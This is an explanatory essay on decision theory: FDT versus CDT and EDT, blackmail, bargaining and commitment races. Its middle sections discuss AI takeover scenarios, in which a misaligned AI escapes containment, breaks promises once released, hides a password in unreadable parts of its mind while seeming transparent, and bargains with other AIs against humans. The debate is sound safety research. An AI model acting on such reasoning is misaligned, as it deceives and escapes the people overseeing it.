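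EDT agents are also open to a trick that involves no threat. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her that he sends this letter only if either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000, or the rumour is true and she won't. If she is an EDT agent, she pays, because once she has the letter, paying would be proof that the house is sound. But paying has no effect on termites, so her policy only makes her lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay.

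### Unfair offers

Yudkowsky proposes that a responder in the Ultimatum Game accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them, which is milder than rejecting them all. Suppose she thinks 5 dollars each is fair, and the proposer offers her 4 and keeps 6. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars on average, so he would have done better to offer 5. In general, if he tries to keep k dollars, where k is more than 5, she accepts with a probability just under 5/k.

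| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Certain | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | Just under 5/6 | Just under 5 | About 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | Just under 5/7 | Just under 5 | About 2.14 |
| 1 | 9 | Just under 5/9 | Just under 5 | About 0.56 |

A flat refusal would deter the proposer more strongly, but if he honestly believed that 6 and 4 was the fair split, both players would get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's policy, they would still reach a deal about five times in six. Accepting with a probability just under 5/6 makes a deal as likely as possible without letting the proposer gain from asking for 6.

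Committing first doesn't help the proposer. Schelling's house buyer profited from his contract because the seller would take whatever was then best for her. But this responder still accepts slightly less than five times in six when the proposer has irrevocably committed to keeping 6. Yudkowsky also says he would not look for ways to hurt such a proposer in return. A rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, the same as if the two had never dealt with each other.

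The policy requires a responder who can stick to it. Once she has been offered 4, accepting gives her 4 for certain, while randomising gives her about 3.33 on average. A CDT agent who hasn't bound herself will accept, and a proposer who knows this has no reason to offer 4, or even 2. An FDT agent can randomise because she considers how her policy affects which offers she gets, and she can refuse blackmail for the same reason.

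But the FDT formula doesn't imply that 5 is the right share. If the proposer always makes the best reply to the responder's policy, she would do better still by rejecting anything under 9, because he would then offer 9 and keep 1. Yudkowsky's responder starts from a judgement that 5 is fair, and uses the acceptance probabilities to defend it. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he doesn't know how to solve a structural problem here. He was describing properties that he thought a solution must have, and did not claim to have derived them from first principles.

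He had suggested a more general form of the idea, for players who know each other's source code, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player may accept a bargain she considers unfair, as long as the other side also gets less than the fair bargain would have given it. *Cooperative Oracles* attempts to make this mathematically precise. Each player has a utility function and a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

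### What the view promises

On this view, someone has no reason to threaten an FDT agent if they make threats only when they expect to gain and can predict her response accurately enough for the stakes. Their prediction must also depend on her decision procedure, as it does when they simulate her or follow her reasoning. The argument doesn't cover people who would threaten her whether or not she gives in. Even when the conditions hold, she may be unlucky, since at an error rate of 0.09%, about one refuser in 1,100 loses the million.

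Agents reach fair deals only under further assumptions. Before making an offer, the proposer has to know how the responder would react to each possible offer. The two also need similar ideas of what is fair, or some of their deals will fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has to know that their choices are logically dependent. An FDT agent defects against someone whose choice is logically independent of hers.

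Yudkowsky and Soares think these conditions will often hold, at least roughly. People have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to take it into account. Computer programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face such problems frequently.

### Acting against one's known interest

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) tested FDT with a case he called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated her, planning to put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that she had predicted "right". The agent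 is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

FDT tells her to take the left box. On average, a policy of taking it loses her a trillion-trillionth of the value of her life, while a policy of taking the right box loses her almost exactly $100. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT implies. He proposes that every decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

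Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replied in comments on MacAskill's essay that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem. Under those probabilities, an agent who would take the left box almost never finds a bomb in it. He compares pointing to the one case in a trillion trillion to a gambler complaining that a very good bet looks foolish now that he has lost it.

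Demski's reply defends the policy well, but MacAskill can accept that the policy was a good bet. A gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could walk out without paying. The reply works only for someone who already accepts that the agent should act on the earlier probabilities.

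Wei Dai pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw a left box with no bomb, an agent who sees a bomb knows the predictor has made a mistake, and under updateless decision theory she should take the right box. If the simulation saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent would then take the right box, because her choice matters to her only if she is real. Updateless decision theory can't give this answer, because under it an agent cares about her copies as much as about herself. Dai granted that this could be a problem for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but saw little reason to build those values into an AI.

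The same disagreement arises over blackmail. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on any future blackmailer. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

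### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents get more of what they want. They limit this claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. A problem in which a mind reader rewards people for following EDT is unfair, because the reward depends on their theory rather than their actions. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they have no formal definition of fairness. They mention a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of the FDT agent does, which seems unfair to the FDT agent even though the rules refer only to actions.

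Schwarz replied that the result depends on how success is measured. Among people who have already received the letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Over a lifetime, refusers may do better because they receive fewer letters. A commenter defending FDT argued that situations where it does worse are either impossible or less likely than those where it does better. Schwarz granted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

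He also described a case where he could find no sense in which FDT agents do better. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. Her father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might never have been born, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells her to have children. A CDT agent facing the same choice stays childless and is happier. The defender objected that if every ancestor reasoned this way, the story has no consistent beginning. Schwarz answered that the case involves no contradiction, because he had assumed only a significant probability that the father's choice matched hers.

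MacAskill suggests that CDT is a theory of which act is right, while much of the case for FDT concerns which decision procedure is best to have. A causal decision theorist can consider both questions and, like Lewis and Parfit in reply to Gauthier, judge the disposition to refuse blackmail good but the refusal itself wrong. Demski replies that in many of these problems, CDT and EDT agents choosing a procedure for later use would pick FDT over their own theory, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. He considers this a serious defect in CDT and EDT because he thinks the best procedures should lead to the best acts.

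### What counts as the same procedure

FDT also needs to separate predictions that depend on an agent's procedure from those that merely correlate with her choice. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The predictor isn't running anything like the agent's procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) gives a sharper example with two predictors. One checks for a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time. The other runs a simulation that is right 99.9% of the time and fails in exactly the same cases. The two always make the same prediction, yet FDT recommends taking two boxes against the first and one against the second.

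If that is right, an FDT agent would refuse a blackmailer who predicted her response by simulating her but pay one who predicted it from her nationality, even if the two had been equally accurate. Demski accepts that FDT may take both boxes when the predictor's method is crude, and is not sure that this is a mistake. He adds that the link can be partial. Suppose an agent takes both boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots, including her, read as children. Imagining her choosing differently might then mean imagining that 10% choosing differently too.

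MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He describes a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign where an ordinary one would leave it out, and vice versa. The two machines compute the same thing if the sign has the opposite meaning there, but different things if it has the usual meaning. Whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure would then depend on how someone chose to interpret the predictor's outputs.

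Demski agrees the difficulty is serious, but thinks every decision theory must eventually face it. CDT also needs someone to supply a graph of what causes what. He points out that updateless decision theory is well defined for one-player games. This covers a blackmailer only if she can be modelled as part of the environment, reacting to predictions in a fixed way. He says it doesn't cover games with several players, so it leaves open what happens when the blackmailer also chooses a policy.

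Schwarz adds that an agent can resist blackmail without FDT. A CDT agent with a strong sense of pride may prefer to bring a blackmailer down with her rather than pay hush money. Refusing then has the best consequences by her own values, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Similarly, if an agent cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own, cooperating is her best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about what happens to others.

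## The view that good decision theory does not make agents kind to the powerless

Soares argued in 2022 that LDT does not make agents friendly in general, though LDT agents cooperate in some games where CDT agents would defect. In his view, people who infer general friendliness from this cooperation misread the theory. Some of them hope, for example, that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. His standard example is a paperclipper, an imaginary AI far more capable than any human that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It cooperates with another LDT agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because it gets more paperclips that way, and it would turn humans into paperclips for the same reason.

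His argument has four steps:

1. An LDT agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants.
2. If the other party can't reward or punish it later, this happens only when the other party's choice depends on its own.
3. Humans who build a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with theirs) will not understand it well enough to make their choices depend on what it does later.
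4. It therefore has no reason to share anything with them.

The first two steps are about decision theory and assume that the agent doesn't already care about the other party. The third is a prediction about people and AI. Most of Soares's critics accept his account of LDT but dispute that prediction, or argue that somebody else would offer the AI something in return for sparing humanity.

### When cooperation pays

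Soares illustrates the first two steps with a variant of Newcomb's problem. Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever she expects the agent to do. An LDT agent takes both boxes, because their contents don't depend on its choice.

For the same reason, an LDT agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock "cooperates" whatever the agent does, so, with the payoffs given earlier, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

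The answer can change if the agent also expects to meet others who care how it treats rocks. Suppose that 10% of its opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with a rock. Cooperating with everyone earns 2, while defecting against everyone earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Cooperating with rocks is the better policy as long as they make up less than half of all opponents.

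How an LDT agent treats the powerless therefore depends partly on which other agents exist. Soares thinks few civilisations would punish an AI for exploiting humans. He adds that the amount each could offer the AI matters, not their number, and that all of them together would probably offer less than the AI could take from humanity.

### The decision to release an AI

Humans who hold the paperclipper in a sealed computer might seem able to bargain with it, by offering to release it in return for half the universe (half of what a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach). Soares first answers that it would manipulate them or hack its way out. He also expects that, in practice, some bureaucracy would release it because competitors were close behind. For the sake of argument, though, he supposes that nobody can hack the humans and that the choice is really theirs.

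The humans examine the AI's code, don't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep its promise at 50%. A 50% chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of the universe on average. That seems better than what they can expect from the next AI somebody builds, so they let it out. But they would also release a treacherous AI, because it would look the same to them. Once free, an AI can get the whole universe by breaking its promise, instead of the half it would get by keeping it.

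Let g be the share that the humans ask for, and p the probability that they would have spotted and refused an AI that was going to betray them. A policy of keeping its promise gets the AI 1 − g, while a policy of breaking it gets the AI everything with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing. Keeping the promise is better only if p is greater than g. To get half the universe, the humans therefore need a better than even chance of spotting and refusing an AI that would betray them. Their 50% estimate doesn't give them that chance, because they would have made the same estimate whatever the AI was going to do.

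An AI that meant to keep its promise to humans would have reason to make its mind easy for them to read. But it would have even more reason to seem readable while hiding something. Soares imagines an AI with a password buried in a part of its mind that humans can't understand. The AI would cooperate with anyone who found the password, which another superintelligence could do. It would betray the humans and still be able to trade with any partner that could understand its mind.

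Competition between AI developers makes the humans' position worse. Suppose the next company's AI wants staples, and its developers will release it without asking for anything in return. The paperclipper can refuse the humans' offer of half the universe and let the staple AI be released instead, on the understanding that the staple AI will fill three quarters of it with paperclips and keep a quarter for staples. Both AIs do better than if the paperclipper had accepted the humans' terms, but the deal requires them to predict each other accurately, as in the acausal bargaining described earlier.

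The humans also have to specify what they want. If they ask for half the universe in diamonds, the AI must have a concept that matches what they mean, and they must be able to confirm that its promise uses that concept and not a similar one. This would be even harder if they asked for whatever is good.

### Would people who could check a bargain need one?

Soares argues that people who could check such a bargain could more easily build an aligned AI, one that shares their goals. To trust the bargain, they would have to establish that the AI will do good things for them because of a complicated deal, and he thinks it would be easier to establish that an AI will do so unconditionally.

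He suggests they could use this ability by keeping the paperclipper suspended unless it writes the code for a second AI, one that they can see would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity would want after full reflection. If the paperclipper refused, they could store it and try a different superintelligence.

This is a good answer to the objection that checking a design is often easier than inventing one, because the paperclipper does the inventing. But the 99.9% is less secure, because the AIs the humans might produce could all have a policy of refusing very unequal terms, like a responder in the Ultimatum Game who rejects low offers. Trying again would then only bring another refusal, and the humans might have to offer more. They would still need to read the second AI's code well enough to trust it. Soares is probably right that being able to do this would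 solve much of the alignment problem, though that is an engineering judgement and doesn't follow from LDT.

### Asking for only one star

The AI keeps its promise when p is greater than g, so humans might do better to ask for very little. Soares considers a request for a single star system, and estimates that an AI would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide to refuse it. The probability of 75 heads in a row is about one in 40 billion trillion, so the AI would refuse only if it thought the probability that the humans' decision had depended on its conduct was even lower.

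Soares thinks a superintelligence could be that confident. It could devote the resources of a star to studying how humans work, scan their brains and check whether they had noticed the password. If they had never looked in the right place, it would find evidence of that. He grants that humans would probably be more likely to release an aligned AI than a misaligned one, but says this is irrelevant to the paperclipper, which cares only whether these humans would have refused to release it if it had been going to betray them.

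Soares is less confident about AIs that don't value every additional star equally. An AI that mainly wanted to protect its own reward signal might have little use for the last star system, and might give it up for a small chance of getting something in return. He still expects humanity to get nothing, but acknowledges that his numbers or his arguments may be wrong.

### Payment by others and simulated worlds

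Kind civilisations elsewhere might pay the AI to spare humanity. Soares replies that they would have to pay in paperclips, and that the same resources would buy more happy lives in places where no paperclipper was in charge. He thinks it more likely that an AI would scan human brains, store the scans and later sell them to passing aliens. Some people might then live on, but because of the aliens' compassion rather than the AI's good decision theory.

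Some also hope that the AI will behave well because it suspects it is in a simulation and may be watched. Soares sees no particular reason for it to expect a reward for kindness. The simulators might want it to pursue its own goals well, or to fill the world with corkscrews. He also thinks that humans at their present level could not fool it, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation they could run. The AI could test for this by solving problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers.

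Humans could instead promise to run many copies of the AI later, using the half of the universe that it gave them, and to reward the copies that shared. The AI would then be unsure whether it was the original or a copy. Soares compares what it would get:

- If it takes everything, the humans never run any copies, and it gets 1 universe-share.
- If it gives up half and the humans spend 1% of the whole on rewards, it gets 0.51.

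The number of copies makes no difference to an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips. The humans can't compensate it in full, because they can offer only what it gave them. Soares answers that an LDT agent would ignore the humans if they threatened to make the copies suffer.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replied that Soares had not addressed the best version of the idea. In that version, people in worlds where humanity has built an aligned AI and spread across the universe run simulations of societies about to build their first superintelligence. The simulations are realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. If a simulated AI commits to leaving the humans on Earth alone for at least a billion years, they give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, the best it can hope for is a server to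 run on. It must make the commitment before it becomes intelligent enough to test whether its world is real.

Let s be the AI's probability that it is in such a simulation. If it spares Earth, it gains 10 planets with probability s and loses 1 planet with probability 1 − s. Sparing Earth is therefore better whenever s is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi's proposal avoids Soares's 0.51 calculation because humanity asks for only one planet and offers in return resources that the AI never gave it. He also denies that the proposal is a threat, since he wants every simulated AI to end up glad that he created it. He admits that people in successful worlds give up 10 planets to save one elsewhere. Someone who wants as much total happiness as possible should reject that trade. He would accept it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

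### How much could the successful worlds pay?

Soares first objected that the AI would be giving up the whole universe for a small reward, but he withdrew this after Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for only one planet. Soares still maintained that the simulations make no difference, because an AI that cares about paperclips everywhere would consider how many it gains in total, and running a trillion simulations doesn't increase that total. Greenblatt agreed that predicting what the AI would do could work just as well as simulating it.

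This turns the proposal into a trade between worlds. The trade makes most sense if reality has many branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. If humanity succeeds in a fraction 1/X of the branches and uses 1/Y of its resources there for such deals, the offer is worth 1/(XY) of a universe. Soares accepts that the offer is worth taking if this is more than the AI would give up by sparing humanity.

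An AI that spared the Earth would probably lose more from delay than from giving up the planet itself. If it couldn't strip the Earth for raw materials, it might start expanding into space later, and the universe's expansion carries some galaxies out of reach every year. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. The table shows how long a delay various offers would make up for at that rate, if the AI values all resources equally.

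| Branches where humanity succeeds | Share of resources paid | Value of the offer | Delay it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 50 years |
| 1 in a billion | Everything | 1 in a billion | 5 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in a million billion | Under 3 minutes |

Greenblatt proposed figures like those in the first row, but counted all naturally evolved civilisations, not only humanity. Matolcsi puts the loss as high as one part in 100 million a year if alien civilisations are also expanding and would claim whatever the AI was slow to reach. At that rate, the same offer would cover only one year.

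Soares doubts that humanity succeeds in even close to 1% of branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may only be unsure how hard the problem is. If it is too hard for people like us, humanity may fail in almost every branch that starts from the present. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the survivors in the successful branches couldn't buy the failed branches a single star with everything they had.

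Matolcsi answered that the branches needn't have separated recently, since someone in a branch that separated 200 years ago could pay too. Soares replied that people in such branches would have many more doomed populations to choose from and less reason to care about ours. The people who care most about us are in the branches most like ours, and if we fail, almost everyone in those branches fails too.

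Matolcsi and Greenblatt then asked how Soares could think his own work mattered. Suppose that without him the chance of an AI takeover would be higher by one part in 10 billion. Small quantum events before his birth could have led to a different person being born, so it takes very little luck to change humanity's chances by that amount, which is far larger than the chance of guessing 75 coin tosses correctly. Soares agreed that quantum events would probably have such an effect over 50 years, because different people would be born. He had meant his most extreme figure for people who can already see the AI's factories coming towards them. That figure therefore gives little support to the claim that nobody in any similar branch would have enough resources to trade.

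The AIs in different branches would also want different things, and the survivors might not know whether to make paperclips or gold obelisks for them. Matolcsi proposes that each successful branch choose at random among the AIs that humans might plausibly have built, and make what that AI wants. If paperclippers rule 1% of the failed branches, about 1% of the successful branches will make paperclips.

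Soares argued that most of the civilisations the survivors imagined would never have existed, so a real AI could be almost certain that it wasn't in one of their simulations. He gave up this objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi, because the simulators could look for a real species about to launch a misaligned AI and make the offer to that AI. He also conceded that an AI should accept such offers if it can't tell a convincing simulation from reality. But he thinks accepting amounts to selling humanity to nearby aliens, and he expects that what the aliens did with people would more often be strange than nice.

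### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could in effect insure one another against extinction. Imagine three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. Each adopts a policy that, if it keeps control, it will give resources to AIs elsewhere in return for sparing the civilisations that lost control, as long as those civilisations would have done the same. Each planet's chance of extinction falls from 1/2 to 1/8, because its people now die only if all three planets lose control.

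That result depends on the failures being independent. If the problem is equally hard everywhere and the three planets always succeed or fail together, the chance of extinction remains 1/2. Soares thinks failures are highly correlated, but Greenblatt replied that the scheme needs very few successes. If sparing a civilisation takes one part in 100 million of a universe, a single survivor could save 999 others by giving up about one part in 100,000 of its resources.

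Soares also doubts that capable civilisations would join. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour who asks healthy non-smokers to share an insurance policy. Greenblatt answered that people would want to sign up before they learned which of them were competent. He likened this to a counterfactual mugging in which an obscure digit of pi, which the agent could calculate but hasn't, replaces the coin toss. An updateless agent pays even after working out the digit.

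Soares distinguishes the two cases because an agent loses very little by ignoring a digit of pi, whereas a civilisation that ignored its own competence would be ignoring much of what it knows about its own reasoning. He is suspicious of any contract that becomes void if the buyer thinks about it too hard. This part of the disagreement is about decision theory, and Soares admits that nobody has a good account of how an updateless agent should treat facts it could work out by thinking.

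A more ambitious idea is that an updateless agent should go back to a point where it doesn't yet know which agent it is. It might then prefer a policy under which the strong spare the weak, since it could turn out to be either. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has asked how far back such an agent should go, and whether it should ignore even its own values. LDT as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it doesn't require this. A paperclipper that judges policies by the number of paperclips they produce has no reason to choose as if it might have wanted something else.

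### How cheap would kindness be?

An AI might also spare people because it cared about them slightly, which would require no bargain. Christiano has defended this possibility at length. It is consistent with Soares's account of LDT, because an AI that wants humans to live gets more of what it wants by sparing them.

Greenblatt thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want. He agrees with Soares that decision theory won't get humanity a large share of the universe, but says they disagree about tiny shares. Even a trillionth would be roughly 40 billion star systems, based on Soares's estimate of the total number.

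But the AI would have to be kind when kindness required a large sacrifice. At Ord's rate, an AI willing to give up a trillionth of the universe for humans would accept a delay of less than two days, while one willing to give up a millionth would accept 5,000 years. Delay may also endanger the AI if rivals could use the time to build a competitor. Greenblatt thinks that an AI with this much concern for humans might still kill hundreds of millions of people while taking control. Christiano considers some kindness plausible, but he still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

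Soares thinks that giving an AI even this much compassion is about as hard as aligning it completely. An AI trained on human writing might well have some preferences about humans, but Matolcsi points out that people could find those preferences horrifying. The cost estimates show that a small amount of the right kind of concern could save many lives, but not that an AI is likely to have it.

### Deals before an AI takes over

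Humans have more to bargain with while they can still shut an AI down. They could promise it something in return for admitting that its goals differ from theirs. The AI would make the admission first, so humans could see it before deciding whether to give the AI what they promised. In Soares's release case, by contrast, they have to guess what the AI will do after they have lost control.

The AI would compare the offer with its prospects if it stayed hidden. Suppose it has a 2% chance of taking over the universe, and the humans offer it 5% of the universe, with a 60% chance that they will keep their promise. The deal gives it 3% of the universe on average, so it should accept. If its chance of taking over were 10%, it should refuse. An AI that mainly wants to survive would be easier to persuade, because the deal raises its chance of surviving from 2% to 60%. The AI could also keep quiet and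 hope that some later AI will share its goals, but that is a poor gamble unless some mechanism makes this likely.

Matolcsi's proposal includes a similar offer, because he doesn't want to reward only AIs that seize power and then behave well. If a capable AI in a simulation chooses not to scheme and lets its developers change its goals, the simulators keep a copy of it from before the change. They later revive the copy and reward it at least as generously as an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

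In all these deals, people have to keep their side after they have got what they wanted. This puts them in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker, and an AI that expects them to reason as CDT agents do will not trust them. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost him only one part in a hundred million of his money. He later softened his commitment, and now promises to support the scheme if humanity succeeds and no serious new objection has emerged.

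## The view that rational agents can commit themselves into conflict

Soares's paperclipper takes everything from humans because they cannot reward or punish it. Agents of roughly equal power, by contrast, can do each other serious harm. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that such agents can end up in a disastrous fight because each wants to commit itself before learning what the other has committed to, which he called a commitment race.

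### Why agents would race

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected future consequences. He calls them consequentialists, a word that philosophers often use more broadly. Such agents don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever they expect resisting to be worse, even if the threat is malicious. He also calls them bullies because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating.

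Reputation usually limits both tendencies. Even a consequentialist won't give a school bully their lunch money if that would invite more bullying. But reputation matters less when a single encounter has very high stakes, and it can help a bully. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and both initially believe that one of them will forever punish any departure from the arrangement she prefers. The other player then does best to accept that arrangement.

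If two consequentialists play Chicken, the first to throw her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other gets a payoff of 4, and the other gets 1. A potential victim of a threat can similarly protect itself by committing never to give in, but only if the other party learns of this before committing to the threat.

An agent moves "first" here if, as it thinks, it fixes its own policy before learning the other agents' policies, regardless of who commits earlier in clock time. Suppose that one agent correctly predicts what a second agent will demand on Friday, adapts to it, and commits on Monday. The second agent has learned nothing about the first by Friday, so in Kokotajlo's sense it moved first, although it committed four days later.

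Ignorance can be an advantage. An agent that knows almost nothing about its opponent may commit to a plan that favours itself and to going to war if the opponent refuses. A better-informed consequentialist opponent can predict this commitment, so it goes along with the plan.

Acausal bargaining makes the problem worse, because each agent's reasoning is what the other observes. Bluffing is impossible, because an accurate model includes the agent's real intentions. An agent also can't safely put off bargaining until it has finished thinking, because working out what the other would do already exposes it to the other's demands. No real agent can see all the implications of what it knows at once, so it has to decide how long to think before it commits. More thought might lead to a wiser commitment, but it might also reveal a demand that the agent would then find it best to accept. Kokotajlo adds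 that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, which gives consequentialists a reason to do it early. (Whether updatelessness makes the race better or worse is a matter of dispute.)

The disaster comes when two agents make commitments without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. Their standards for telling a bully's demand from a reasonable request differ slightly. When they meet many years later, each judges the other to be a bully, and their commitments lock them into all-out war. He doesn't claim that this is the likely outcome, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that solving bargaining might matter even more than giving AIs the right values. People might end up wishing they had built an AI that only wanted to make paperclips, rather than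 one that shared human values but had bound itself to fight others across the universe.

### When a fight is worth risking

A costly fight always leaves the parties worse off ex post than some settlement would have. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni points out that capable agents may still fight, because they have to choose their policies ex ante, while they are unsure about each other, and the best policy available may then carry some risk of a fight.

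In the game of Chicken described earlier, daring is the better choice if the other driver swerves with a probability above 6/7. Two drivers who each put that probability at 0.9 therefore both dare and crash.

| | Other swerves (0.9) | Other dares (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Dare | 4 | −5 | 3.1 |

If either had known what the other would do, she would have swerved and got 1 instead of −5. Yet neither miscalculated.

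The same crash can happen even when the drivers' beliefs about each other are accurate. Suppose that for nine drivers in ten, a crash is worth −50 instead of −5. At a one-in-ten risk of meeting someone who dares, daring is worth −1.4 to these drivers, so they swerve. The remaining tenth dare. Everyone knows these proportions, but no driver can tell which kind she is facing, so 0.9 is the right estimate of the chance that the other driver will swerve. In about one meeting in a hundred, both drivers will still dare and crash.

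How much risk an agent will accept depends on how bad a crash would be for it. A driver who would get −1 from a crash does better by daring if the other driver's chance of daring is below one in three. DiGiovanni therefore worries most about agents with extreme preferences or beliefs. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he disagrees with people who are confident that intelligence alone guarantees this.

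The choice between committing early and waiting to learn more can itself be a game of Chicken. An agent that waits and finds that the other has committed to daring has to swerve and gets 1. If both wait, they may both swerve and get 3 each. An agent that commits early gets 4 if the other waited and −5 if the other also committed. These are the same payoffs as before, so an agent does better to commit if it is confident enough that the other will wait.

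### Two kinds of commitment problem

Fearon's first explanation for war, private information, also produces fights that are worth risking ex ante. Suppose two states dispute a pie worth 10. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, and a war would cost the challenger 2. The defender's cost is either 1 or 4, and only the defender knows which. A low-cost defender therefore expects 4 from fighting and a high-cost defender expects 1, and each will accept any share at least that large.

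The challenger can safely demand 6, since either kind of defender will accept the remaining 4. It could also demand 9, but only a defender with high costs would accept. A refusal leads to war, which is worth 3 to the challenger. If the chance that the defender has high costs is 60%, demanding 9 is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 on average. This is more than 6, so the challenger demands 9, and war occurs 40% of the time.

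Asking the defender about its costs wouldn't help, because a defender with high costs would also claim they were low. Fearon showed that in a model of this kind, an announcement that costs nothing generally leaves the risk of war unchanged. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, carry more information. But they are convincing only if a less determined state would hesitate to send them, often because they create a real danger of war. A state may therefore rationally increase the risk of war to show it is willing to fight.

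Fearon finds this problem in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate its resolve. Three days before this warning, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

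States may also disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and they knew how much their own army had improved. But if the Japanese had simply told them this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

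Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information assign the same probabilities. On this view, two rational agents can disagree about who would win only if at least one of them has private information. The mathematician Robert Aumann also concluded that rational agents cannot agree to disagree, meaning that if their rationality is common knowledge, their different estimates can't be.

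This limits when the two drivers can crash if each believes the other will swerve with probability 0.9. If one driver knew that the other held this belief about her, she would predict that he was going to dare, and she would swerve. States may lack such knowledge because their rivals keep secrets. Agents in a commitment race have a reason to avoid learning about each other's demands, since doing so could weaken their own position. DiGiovanni also questions whether AIs would have the same prior beliefs. If they didn't, they could disagree even with identical information.

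Fearon's second explanation is that states can't credibly promise to uphold a bargain. Suppose two states are dividing a pie worth 10, and a war would cost each of them 2. One state would win a war today with probability 0.8, but next year with probability only 0.2. Attacking today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to it. Its rising neighbour would get nothing on average from that war, so it would promise the declining state a permanent share of 7 to avoid it. But next year fighting will be worth nothing to the declining state, so the neighbour could take back almost the whole pie without provoking a war. The declining state foresees this and attacks now.

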